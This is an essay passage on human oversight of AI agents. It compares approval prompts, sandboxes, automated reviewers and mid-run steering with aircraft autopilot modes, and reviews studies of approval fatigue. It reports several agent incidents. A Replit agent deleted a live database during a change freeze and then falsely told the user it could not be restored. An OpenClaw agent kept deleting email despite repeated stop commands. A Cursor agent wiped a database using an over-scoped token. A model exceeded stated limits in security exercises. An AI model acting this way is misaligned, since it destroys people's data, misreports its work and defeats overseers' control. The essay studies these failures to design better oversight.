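By default, Codex sends its approval requests to the user. With the automated reviewer on, most requests go to a second model instead, and the sandbox doesn't change. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar setup inside the company, where the reviewer is on, Codex must stay in a sandbox, and it needs approval to reach unfamiliar internet addresses but not expected ones.

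### Browser agents and personal agents

A browser agent works on websites by clicking and typing, so a person can intervene by using the same page. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 agentic systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They distinguished interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the person operates the page or does a step of the work. ChatGPT agent pauses when a site requires a login and asks the user to take over its browser (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*). The user can then type a password on the page rather than in the chat.

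Takeover closely resembles touch control steering, in which the pilot briefly flies by hand during CMD. The person's clicks act on the page but do not change the agent's goal. When the person hands the browser back, the agent presumably resumes its task from whatever the page now shows. Feng and colleagues point out that designers still have to decide what happens to a half-finished action when the person steps in.

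Some browser agents also have a watch mode, which requires the person to supervise while the agent is on a sensitive site, such as a bank or an email account. Feng and colleagues compare this to the rule that Tesla drivers keep their hands on the wheel while the car drives itself, and note that people can comply without paying attention. Watch mode may still work better than the long watches in the vigilance experiments, because it applies only to the few minutes when an error would do serious harm. It loses that advantage if designers turn it on for too many sites.

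Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, handle everyday tasks like email and shopping. Their actions often reach other people or cost money, so a sandbox around a project folder would not help much. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four answers to a prompt about an action on a connected account: deny it, allow it once, allow it along with future low-risk actions on the same account, or, for some personal accounts, always allow such actions. The third answer is a sensible compromise, but it lets the system decide which actions are low-risk. Someone who considers a short email to their manager serious may disagree with its decision.

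### How many agents can a person stop?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) recorded what the makers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed by the end of 2025. The makers of 20 agents documented a way to pause or stop them. Four agents that could run by themselves had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw an agent from use.

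Being able to stop an agent is different from being able to redirect it. With five of the 30 agents, including two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, users could not easily intervene or steer until the agent finished. Five of the 30 offered a watch mode. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the agents' behaviour, so an agent could have a stop button that its maker never documented, or a documented one that works badly.

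The Index also shows why a prompt is a poor fit for many business agents. A company's staff set the agent's triggers and limits in advance, and an incoming email or database change then starts it with nobody watching. HubSpot Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. People exercise most of their control over such an agent before it starts, much as an airline crew enters a route before take-off, except that the crew stays in the cockpit.

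These counts are a year old, and at least one of the descriptions is out of date. Staufer and colleagues found that agents used by programmers asked for explicit confirmation of sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. Claude Code now defaults to auto and usually edits files in the project folder without asking.

### Do people read what they approve?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips these prompts.

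Users who approve 97% of proposed actions may still be reviewing them carefully, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% if 97 of every 100 were harmless. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the 39% of written plans that its users reject. The comparison is not quite fair, because rejecting a plan is how users ask for changes to it. A better interpretation is that people can usefully discuss a plan but can mostly only approve or reject a single shell command.

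Anthropic also tested carelessness more directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

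In this experiment, human approval added almost nothing to the automated check. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands and let 110 through.

People may be more careful in ordinary use, because the testers were not working on their own code and would not have had to deal with any damage. A programmer late in a long day might do no better, though. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its agents work longer without waiting for anyone. The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each side caught, and a reviewer can catch more of them by also blocking more harmless commands, which slows users down.

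Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their modes, so the difference may reflect the kinds of work they do in each. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

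Anthropic's staff seem to trust the reviewer. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic as saying almost everyone there uses auto mode.

#### Habits change with experience

An earlier Anthropic study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode existed. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with at least 750 sessions, this was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

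These two changes fit together if experienced users are replacing approval of each action with monitoring. With the prompts turned off, a user can no longer stop a mistake by refusing the action, and has to notice the mistake and interrupt. Monitoring is closer to how a crew supervises an autopilot in CMD. It depends on the user watching, and a higher interruption rate suggests that at least some users are.

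The rise in automatic approval may have other explanations. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so some of the rise may come from people setting up the product the way they already wanted it, as The Greek Courier notes. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start than people who gave up after ten. And most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so many users could look away and still be back in time to catch a problem. But the longest turns lasted far longer, and their 99.9th percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

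People can also become more likely to approve an agent's work over time when they review finished work instead of single commands. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. From the first tenth of people's reviews to the last, it rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

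Yu and colleagues think the best explanation for the rise in approval of agents' changes is habituation, in which reviewers look less closely after many good experiences. They think this partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers did not simply become more lenient with everyone. The agents' changes did not get smaller either.

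I don't find this last piece of evidence very strong, because better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved, and they say they cannot rule it out. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found that approval rose with experience, but it used the same data, so it does not settle the question. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence of inattention, because those commands were dangerous by design.

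### What do people want to hand over?

These figures describe programmers, who may be unusually willing to let software run on its own. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine scenarios from a set of 45, one from each of nine areas of life, giving 2,601 ratings in total. The main question was how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

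When rating how much automation they wanted, respondents chose "none" in 16% of ratings and "the entire amount" in 15%, so most answers were in between. On a scale from 0 to 4, they wanted the most automation for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and the least for mental health and emotional support (1.51). They trusted an AI agent working alone less than a human worker or a human-agent team.

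Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or has the final say. Some written answers fit this well, such as one from a respondent who wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept a right to review, choose or override, while 48% asked the AI to carry out a task or produce the result itself. The survey shows a clear preference for partial automation, but it gives less support to the idea that most people want an approval step.

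People may not think to ask an agent to check with them before acting until they see one act without checking. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) screened 64 Virginia Tech students and had 20 of them, all studying computer science, do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send messages. In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing it to the student first.

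All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a concern. On a scale from 1 to 5, their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10, although most students thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when people regret an agent's competent action because they would not have authorized it.

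The students had, in a sense, authorized the agent to send the email, since the task was to draft and send one. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a person to look first. A user who tells an agent to "write and send" an email may still expect to approve the draft before it goes out.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people become wary when an action can't be undone and other people will see it, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They draw a comparison with a task in which the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. The stakes there were higher, but students wanted the agent to seek less approval. However, the agent did not submit anything, so students could still check its answer before it mattered. The result therefore shows that students distinguished advice from action,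 but not whether irreversibility or an outside audience bothered them more. The study was also small, and all its participants were new to this kind of agent.

The two studies suggest that designers could vary settings by action, as with the office agent that may read but not send. Codex and Claude Code let users write such rules, but someone has to anticipate the action and write the rule before the agent attempts it.

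### Do these settings change what human input means?

These products' settings may seem to differ from control-wheel steering (CWS) in that they change how often an agent asks the user, whereas CWS changes what a person's input does. On a newer 737, for example, pulling the column sets a new target instead of disconnecting the autopilot. The table compares the main settings with the autopilot on this point.

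| Setting | What the setting changes | What a person's input does | Nearest autopilot position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | How often the agent asks | Allows or refuses one proposed action | None, since the three positions involve no requests for permission |
| Allowlist | Which actions need no prompt | Allows a whole class of actions in advance | CMD, with some actions approved beforehand |
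| Sandbox | What the agent's actions can reach | Widens or narrows the boundary | Limits on pitch and bank, which can apply in CWS or CMD |
| Automated reviewer | Who answers the agent's requests | Sets the task and any limits on it | CMD, with a second system checking the first |
| Plan mode | Whether the agent edits or only proposes | Revises the plan or approves it | CMD, while the crew is still checking the route |
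| Watch mode | Whether a person must be watching | Stops the agent if something looks wrong | CMD, with a pilot required to monitor |
| Takeover | Who operates the page | Clicks and types directly | OFF for a short time, as in touch control steering |
| Full access or bypass | Whether most limits apply at all | Sets the task | CMD with very few limits |

CWS is not the nearest match for any setting in the table. Approval prompts, allowlists and automated reviewers fit the contrast well, because they mainly affect how often the agent asks or who answers. A sandbox does not, because it restricts what the agent can do even if the agent never asks. In that respect it is more like the attitude limits in CWS, though its limits are harder to exceed.

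Plan mode and takeover are clearer exceptions. The message "fix the login page" makes the agent start editing files in auto mode but write a proposal in plan mode. During a takeover, the person clicks on the website directly instead of the agent. Both settings change what human input does, but neither lets a person nudge a working agent toward a new target that it then keeps.

The feature most like CWS is the limit that a Claude Code user states in conversation. In Manual mode, "don't push" is an instruction that the agent ought to follow. In auto mode, a separate reviewer also enforces it, and it stays in force after the user has moved on to something else. This is a kind of hold, but of a prohibition rather than a direction. Like the L-1011's altitude hold, it can lapse while the user still believes it is on.

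## What would control-wheel steering be for an AI agent?

To build a setting like CWS, a designer could go through the cockpit version part by part and look for an equivalent of each. The result would have to meet seven requirements:

1. The person sets a near-term target, such as one batch of records or one section of a document.
2. The agent does the detailed work and keeps to that target.
3. New input from the person changes the target without ending the task.
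4. The agent does not choose the next target.
5. Limits on what the agent may do apply throughout, whatever the target is.
6. The screen always shows the active mode and the current target.
7. The mode never changes silently.

The first four come from the way the autopilot turns force on the wheel into an attitude. The fifth corresponds to the limits on bank and pitch. The last two come mostly from the accidents, because the L-1011 and the older 737s met those two poorly.

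Keeping to a target is harder to define for an agent than for an autopilot, which can treat anything that doesn't come through the wheel as a disturbance to correct. Suppose an agent is copying files and the network connection drops. Trying again is like correcting for a gust. But if the destination disk is full, the agent might compress the files, copy them somewhere else or delete old ones, and each option would change what the person ends up with. A workable rule is that the agent may change how it reaches the target, but must ask the person before changing the target.

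Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division of control in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*. They want coding agents to have "steerability", which lets users redirect subgoals while the agent keeps control of low-level actions. They argue that a single global autonomy setting can't provide this, because the same user sometimes gives broad directions and sometimes makes precise local changes. To measure steerability, they would have a person intervene, then score how closely the agent's subsequent actions match a reference record of what the person intended. An agent that followed a correction for two steps and then drifted back would score badly, so the measure would also test how well the agent holds a target.

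Wang and colleagues expect people to intervene at control points, moments the agent has identified as important choices. A pilot can push on the wheel at any time, even when the autopilot can't detect that anything important is happening. A faithful version of CWS would need to let people intervene in an agent's work at any time too, because an agent won't stop to ask about mistakes it doesn't recognize.

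On the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the person would do as much of the planning as an operator does, but would redirect the agent as a consultant does, by sending it messages while it works.

### What should the agent hold?

For an agent, holding the last target could mean continuing to work within the last instruction, or completing it and then waiting. Autopilot designers don't have to choose between these, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and holding 8 degrees of pitch has no point of completion. Instructions to an agent often do. An agent that has booked a hotel for Tuesday has nothing left to do, whereas one that answers customers' questions about delivery times could continue for years.

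If the work has an end, an agent that finishes and waits fits the template better, because one that carried on would have to choose its next target. Waiting also limits the damage an outdated instruction can do. Flight 401 kept descending partly because an attitude hold has no end point. But waiting can leave the agent idle for most of a job. If it finishes each batch in four minutes and the person checks once an hour, twelve batches take more than eleven hours. Waiting can also be unsafe. If the agent stops with half a company's customers in one database and half in another, staff may update the wrong one.

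If the work has no end, the agent is useful only if it keeps going, so something else has to bring the person back, such as an expiry date or a maximum number of actions. An agent still quoting Monday's delivery times on Thursday may be unable to detect that they have changed.

Many jobs need both kinds of hold. If someone says during the second batch that phone numbers should include the country code, they will expect the agent to still include it in the twelfth. The agent stops work at the end of each batch but keeps following the rule until the person changes it.

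*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a research assistant that offers a similar choice. Its agent works through a written plan, with steps such as finding topics, searching for papers and summarizing them. In stepwise execution, the agent finishes one step and waits. In continuous execution, it keeps going until it reaches a step that the plan leaves to the person. Continuous execution is more like an autopilot following a programmed route than CWS, because the person has accepted the later targets in advance.

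Some people who tried Cocoa chose stepwise execution so that they could check a list of papers before later steps depended on it. Others let the agent keep running while they read its earlier results, since they could still go back and change them.

### Moving 1,200 customer records

Suppose a company wants an agent to move 1,200 customer records to a new database. The person in charge could approve each record, direct the agent in batches of 100, or delegate the whole job.

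| Arrangement | The person's decisions | The person's time | Records the agent can get wrong before a planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each record | 1,200 | 3 hours 20 minutes, at 10 seconds each | 1 |
| Direct batches of 100 | 12 instructions, plus corrections | 1 hour, at 5 minutes per batch | 100 |
| Delegate the whole job | 1 instruction | 5 minutes, plus a final check | 1,200 |

Approving each record is safest only if the person reads them all. This job would have 1,200 prompts, and Anthropic's testers were approving nearly all the planted commands after 50.

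With batches, five minutes might be enough to look at ten records and write the next instruction, but ten out of 100 is a small sample. If the agent mishandles five customers in each batch, a random check of ten has about a 42% chance of including at least one of them. After three batches, the chance of having seen one is about 80%. A common mistake will show up in the first batch, but a rare one could easily go unnoticed into the fourth.

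Suppose one does. About 5% of customers have refused marketing email. The old database marks them with an N, but the agent has not been copying it, and the new database treats a blank as consent. Halfway through the fourth batch, with 350 records moved, the person notices and types, "N means no marketing email. Copy it across." By then 18 customers have the wrong setting, 15 in the finished batches and three in the current one.

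Feng and colleagues, in their study of agent interfaces, point out that an interrupted agent might stop at once, finish its current step or undo recent work. Here the agent should first finish the record it is working on, because stopping could leave a customer's record with a name but no address. It then copies the N for every record that follows.

A pilot's correction does no more than this. Raising the nose stops a descent, but the aircraft has to climb to regain the height it lost. With the database, the person will probably expect the agent to repair some of the earlier work too. The agent can easily go back and fix the three wrong records in the current batch, since the target is a correct fourth batch.

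The 15 in the finished batches are outside that target. If the agent repaired them without asking, it would be choosing a new target for itself. It might also overwrite changes staff had made since, such as a newsletter sign-up for a customer who phoned yesterday. If it left them alone and didn't mention them, the person might assume the correction had covered everything. The agent should therefore list the 15 and ask whether to correct them, although this gives the person one more decision to make.

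Some effects may be impossible to undo. If the new database sent a newsletter to four of those customers that morning, correcting their records won't unsend it. A limit that applied throughout, such as blocking all outgoing email until the move was complete, would have prevented this even though nobody had noticed the mistake.

A line on the screen such as "Batch 4 of 12, record 351, rule changed at 10:42, stops at 400" could meet the last two requirements. It would show the person what the agent is doing, that it has received the correction, and when it will next wait.

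The example also assumes that a person can intervene partway through a batch. An agent might move each batch with a script that runs for two seconds, and any correction would arrive too late. In NASA's simulator, the aircraft sometimes couldn't keep up with the pilot, but an agent is more likely to be too fast for the person. The designer could use smaller batches, or have the agent prepare each batch for inspection before writing it to the new database.

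### Changing the target of a working agent

Some coding agents already allow mid-run steering. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that lets users type a message while an agent is working, even if the agent hasn't asked for anything. The agent picks up the message at its next safe decision point. The paper also cites background agents from Cursor and OpenAI as evidence that users need to follow and redirect long-running work.

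This meets the requirement that new input shouldn't end the task, but the message doesn't replace the old target as cleanly as a push on the wheel does. An autopilot's pitch target is a single number, and a new one overwrites it. A message to the coding agent is added to a conversation that still contains the earlier instructions, and the model has to infer which still apply. If a user asks for a blue page and later says "make it look more like the home page", it isn't clear whether the page should still be blue.

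A better design would show the current target in a sentence or two, update it after each message, and let the user correct it. The user could then see how the agent had interpreted the message, much as NASA's pilots could see the bank they had commanded.

*SteerSearch* (2026) calls the skill an agent needs here "context-preserving target reassignment". When a new goal arrives, the model should switch to it but still use what it found while pursuing earlier goals. Language models trained only on single search queries did worse when the same questions arrived in pieces, partway through their work.

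*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar skill with 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a map. For each task, a language model wrote an incomplete or mistaken first request and a later message that completed or corrected it. The agent received the later message after taking 60% of the number of actions it took in an uninterrupted run. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and the five other models completed between 23% and 44%. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of receiving the message.

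Newer models have since replaced these and probably do better. But the test was easier than the database example in one respect, because Zou and colleagues designed the messages never to invalidate work the agent had already done. So an agent could pass every test and still leave 15 customers with the wrong setting.

In Cocoa, a researcher highlights a question in a document, the agent proposes a plan, and the researcher edits the steps and assigns each one to the agent or to themselves. If the researcher later edits and reruns a finished step, the agent also reruns the steps after it but keeps the results of earlier ones. This works because searching for papers changes nothing outside the document, whereas rerunning a step that sent emails would send them again.

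Cocoa doesn't fully meet the requirement that the agent let the person choose the next target. When an edit makes the rest of the plan incoherent, the agent replaces the later steps with its own. The researcher can still change the new steps, but some participants wanted to keep the old ones because the results were still useful.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research prototype that works with websites, code and files. The user and the agent first agree on a plan. Once the agent starts work, the user can pause it, type a change or take over its browser, and the screen then shows that the user is in control. A separate check prompts the user to approve actions that the agent may not be able to undo.

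In an hour-long study, 12 people ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and collecting recipes. Ten of them changed the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. One complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to go back to a finished step, change it and rerun the task from there, which Cocoa allows.

Three of the 12 also found it excessive to ask for a change to the plan and then have to approve the new one. In CWS, the pilot's push on the wheel also serves as approval. An agent sometimes has reason to check, because words are more ambiguous than force on a wheel. But if it confirms every correction, steering becomes another series of approval prompts. It could act on clear corrections, show the new target, and ask only when a correction has two plausible meanings or would affect finished work.

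### Do people get better results by steering?

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared people, an agent and the two together on 27 web tasks. The agent highlighted its next action for up to five seconds, then carried it out unless the person objected. The person could also pause the agent, do a few steps manually and then hand the task back. Together they completed 95% of the tasks, while the agent alone completed 48% and people alone 89%. People took about one step per task with the agent and ten without it.

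The saving in effort is impressive, but the users were three of the paper's authors, and a lead of six percentage points over people working alone is less than two tasks out of 27. With a much weaker model, the pair's success rate fell to 81%, so people would have done better without it. The arrangement is also closer to touch control steering than to CWS, because the agent returned to its original task after each intervention.

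*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial in which 99 people worked with an agent in 150 sessions. Users preferred the joint result to what the agent produced alone for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of literature reviews. They may have favoured work they had helped with, but the margins for travel plans and data analyses are large.

People's ratings of the collaboration also suggest when a CWS-like setting would suit them. They were most satisfied with data analysis, at 4.06 out of 5. The agent wrote and ran nearly all the code, and people mainly contributed by asking new questions, which is close to the division of work in CWS. Satisfaction was only 3.06 for literature reviews, where people had strong views about how to organize the papers and often had to give step-by-step instructions. A near-term target works well when the person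 cares about the question and not much about how the agent answers it. Someone who cares about every sentence may find it easier to write the section than to steer an agent through it.

Shao and colleagues also found communication failures in 65% of sessions, such as agents that gave no progress updates. An agent that ignores messages, as some did, fails the third requirement no matter what the interface offers.

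*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had less encouraging results. Its 248 participants, randomly divided into four groups, did six simulated everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. One group could edit the agent's plan, one could intervene while the agent carried it out, one could do both and one could do neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

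| | No involvement in execution | Involvement in execution |
|---|---|---|
| No involvement in planning | 54% | 53% |
| Involvement in planning | 47% | 56% |

None of these average differences was statistically significant, although involvement did increase people's workload. The averages combine tasks where involvement helped with tasks where it hurt. When planning a trip to Japan, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and letting people intervene during execution raised success from 6% to 23%. The plan for setting some alarms was correct from the start, and letting people edit it lowered success from 95% to 75%. An agent that follows its user's corrections will also follow unnecessary ones, just as an autopilot in CWS holds the result of an accidental push.

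### Is it the steering that helps?

None of these trials separates the effect of changing an agent's target from the effect of approving its actions. In the study by He and colleagues, people involved in execution could approve each action, give the agent feedback or specify the action themselves. They specified the action more often (445 times) than they redirected the agent with feedback (254 times). The experiment can't show which of the three options helped with the trip to Japan.

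The test of Magentic-UI with simulated users has a similar problem. On 162 questions that required research and reasoning, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when a language model played a user who had notes on how to solve each question. The agent asked this user for help on only 10% of the questions. But the simulated user also supplied an answer whenever the agent had none, which happened on 18% of the questions, so the improvement came partly from the user answering in the agent's place.

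Feng and colleagues had 16 researchers try both Cocoa and a chat window that used the same underlying agent. The median rating for ease of steering was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat, but ratings of how useful the results were did not differ significantly. Cocoa combined an editable plan, assignable steps and stepwise execution, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that removing these one at a time would have shown which mattered. In the lab, participants gave most steps to the agent. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, particularly strategic decisions and close reading. An hour-long trial may therefore underestimate how much control people will want.

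Shao and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of mid-run input with real users. They tested two versions of an agent that differed only in when people could act. In one, the person and the agent had to take turns, and in the other, either could act at any time. Twenty professionals compared the versions for travel planning and 20 for data analysis, and in each case 14 preferred being able to act at any time. Either result alone could easily be chance, but the combined 28 out of 40 is more convincing. The quality of the work barely changed, rising from 0.81 to 0.84 for travel plans and from 0.79 to 0.81 for data analysis, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison shows that people dislike waiting for their turn, but not whether steering beats approval, because people could redirect the agent in both versions.

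*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates steering from planning and reviewing more cleanly, but its supervisor was a small AI model, not a person. The same model planned the task beforehand, reviewed the result afterwards, or intervened while the other agent was working. Before any special training, intervening during the work improved results the most and hardly changed the number of turns the working agent took. Planning and reviewing helped less or made the results worse, and they made the work longer. An AI supervisor can read everything the agent does without getting bored, so this is better evidence about when to intervene than about whether people would manage it.

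The missing experiment could use the database job. Four groups would direct the same agent through the same 1,200 records, in batches of 100. The first could only approve or reject each finished batch, the second could only change the agent's instructions while it worked, the third could do both, and the fourth could only watch and press stop. The experimenters would plant a few errors, then count the wrong records left at the end and the minutes each person had spent. They would also need to count the correct records that people made wrong by trying to fix them.

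## Where does the comparison with an autopilot break down?

Even if the database experiment showed that people get better results by steering an agent than by approving its actions, a designer would still have to ask how much of the autopilot's record applies to AI agents. A trained pilot uses CWS to control a physical object that moves predictably, while an AI agent works on inboxes, databases and online shops for almost anyone who signs up. Engineers can remove some of these differences, but not all.

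### Instructions need interpreting

In CWS, the autopilot can subtract the aircraft's actual pitch from the target pitch and correct the difference. An agent told to "tidy up my desktop" can't do the same, because it has to guess what the person would count as tidy and has no sensor to measure how far the desktop is from that.

Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, reportedly removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs while cleaning up a desktop. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. Both are among the 695 incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. The requests were ordinary, and the agents seem simply to have misread them.

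An exact target can still be the wrong one, as Flight 401 showed. People can also make many instructions easier to check. For example, a program can verify that an agent has followed the instruction "Move every file older than a year into the archive folder and delete nothing." Similarly, when a controller gives an airline crew a clearance in words, the crew repeats it back, then dials the numbers into the panel.

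Clearer wording seems to help. MindStudio, an AI software company, describes simulated security exercises in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model had to stay within stated limits. In an earlier version of the test, the model went outside them in 60 of 499 runs (12%). After researchers spelled out the limits more explicitly, it went outside them in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

Restricting an agent's permissions can sometimes make its interpretation of a request matter less. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that could only report would have answered the request for eggs with a list. The journalist would then have lost nothing even if the agent had misunderstood "find".

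Better engineering can therefore answer this objection when a program can check the result or a permission can rule out the bad interpretations, but not when the instruction is something like "make this letter warmer". Only a person reading the letter can judge its warmth, so the agent can't hold that target between readings the way an autopilot holds 8 degrees of pitch.

### The agent may have nowhere safe to wait

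A pilot at cruising altitude can usually let go of the wheel for a while. The attitude hold is not safe indefinitely, but the aircraft has room for a small error, and the pilot can normally correct it. An agent may have no comparable margin for error. The customer database was unsafe to leave half-moved, and some single actions do permanent damage. While clearing one project's temporary files, Google's Antigravity agent ran a command that deleted a user's entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

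The best-known deletion happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an AI coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any changes to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked, according to Vanlightly, who writes about software.

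The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's quick-start guide already described this undo feature, including its ability to reverse database changes. Lemkin might not have used it because he had asked the agent whether it existed. Designers should put the undo button on the screen, where the person can find and use it without the agent's help.

An undo function also has to exist before the agent acts. Wang and colleagues argue that reversibility depends on what the agent has permission to do, and that designers can't simply add it to the interface later. A company could give its agent a delete command that moves files to a folder for 30 days, and no command that erases them. It could also save a copy of the database before each batch, somewhere the agent has no permission to delete anything. Replit took similar steps, introducing separate databases and safer rollback, according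 to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

These measures mostly answer the objection for files and records, though they take extra storage. They help much less with payments, public posts and messages. A ten-minute delay on outgoing email gives the sender a chance to cancel, but otherwise the agent would have to ask first or lack permission to act. Asking first would add approval prompts to a setting meant to reduce them, although only for a few kinds of action.

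### Agents are fast, and one person may run many

An airliner takes several seconds to roll into a turn, so the pilot sees the result of an input in time to change it. The user of a coding agent in the Cursor editor had no such chance. While doing routine work in a test environment at the software company PocketOS, the agent used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's main database and the backups stored with it.

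Sometimes the person does have time to intervene but the control doesn't work. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, watched an agent built with OpenClaw delete email from her inbox. Screenshots that Willison describes show her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but the deletions continued. According to Fortune (2026), Yue told followers on X that she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". Fortune wrote that she lost the whole inbox, while Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails.

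Yue's instructions to stop were messages to the agent, so they worked only if the agent acted on them. A pilot's disconnect switch cuts the autopilot off from the controls directly. Agents could easily have a similar switch, a button on the user's phone that halts the program carrying out the agent's actions.

Designers can also slow an agent down, but limiting its actions per minute would not be enough, because one command can delete a whole database. The limit would have to depend on how much each action changes. For instance, a company might let its agent correct records at full speed but require a person to approve any command that deletes more than 20 of them. This gives up some of the agent's speed, but only where an error would do serious damage.

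The number of agents is a harder problem. An airliner normally has two pilots for one autopilot, whereas one person may supervise many agents. Suppose each agent works for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of a person's attention. Five agents take up all of that person's time. With ten, each agent waits ten minutes for every eight it works, so it spends half its time in the queue. The person will be tempted to shorten the checks or let the agents continue without them.

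Engineers can deal with an agent's speed, but they can't give a person more attention. A company that assigns 20 agents to one employee has in practice chosen something close to CMD, whatever setting the screen shows.

### Most users have no training and are not watching

Airline pilots qualify on a particular type of aircraft, return to the simulator regularly, and sit within reach of the controls. Someone who connects an agent to their email usually has no training in supervising it and may leave it unattended while it works.

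Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make up for this. Yue worked on AI safety, but she called her own error a "rookie mistake". She had tried the agent on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, which gave her a reason to trust it with her real one. The real inbox was much larger, and the size turned out to matter. Lemkin, by contrast, had seen problems before the deletion. According to Tom's Hardware, he had complained about rogue changes and made-up data, but was still fairly positive about the product on the eighth day. He discovered the deletion on the ninth.

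Wang and colleagues also include a fatal 2016 Tesla crash. The driver had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months and praised it in videos. Autopilot was on for 37 of the last trip's 41 minutes. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, or about 1%, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

Training did not save the crews who missed a change of mode. Defenders of the comparison could cite this in reply, but it strengthens the objection. If two professional pilots can miss a reversion for several minutes, an untrained person using a phone will probably miss more.

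An agent that waits after each batch of work needs less watching than an aircraft on autopilot. Its user can safely go out for lunch if the work has safe stopping points.

Safe defaults would help too, since many people never change a setting. For example, an agent could start with read-only access to a new account and let the user add permissions one by one. But engineering can't ensure that people understand what they permit or read what they are supposed to check, and approval fatigue suggests that many won't. Employers can train the staff who supervise agents, but it is hard to see who would train everyone else.

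### The agent can lose or exceed its target

The L-1011's autopilot could drop out of altitude hold after a push on the control column, but it had no way to evaluate whether 2,000 feet was a good choice. An agent's model interprets its instructions again at each step, so it can lose track of them or come to read them differently.

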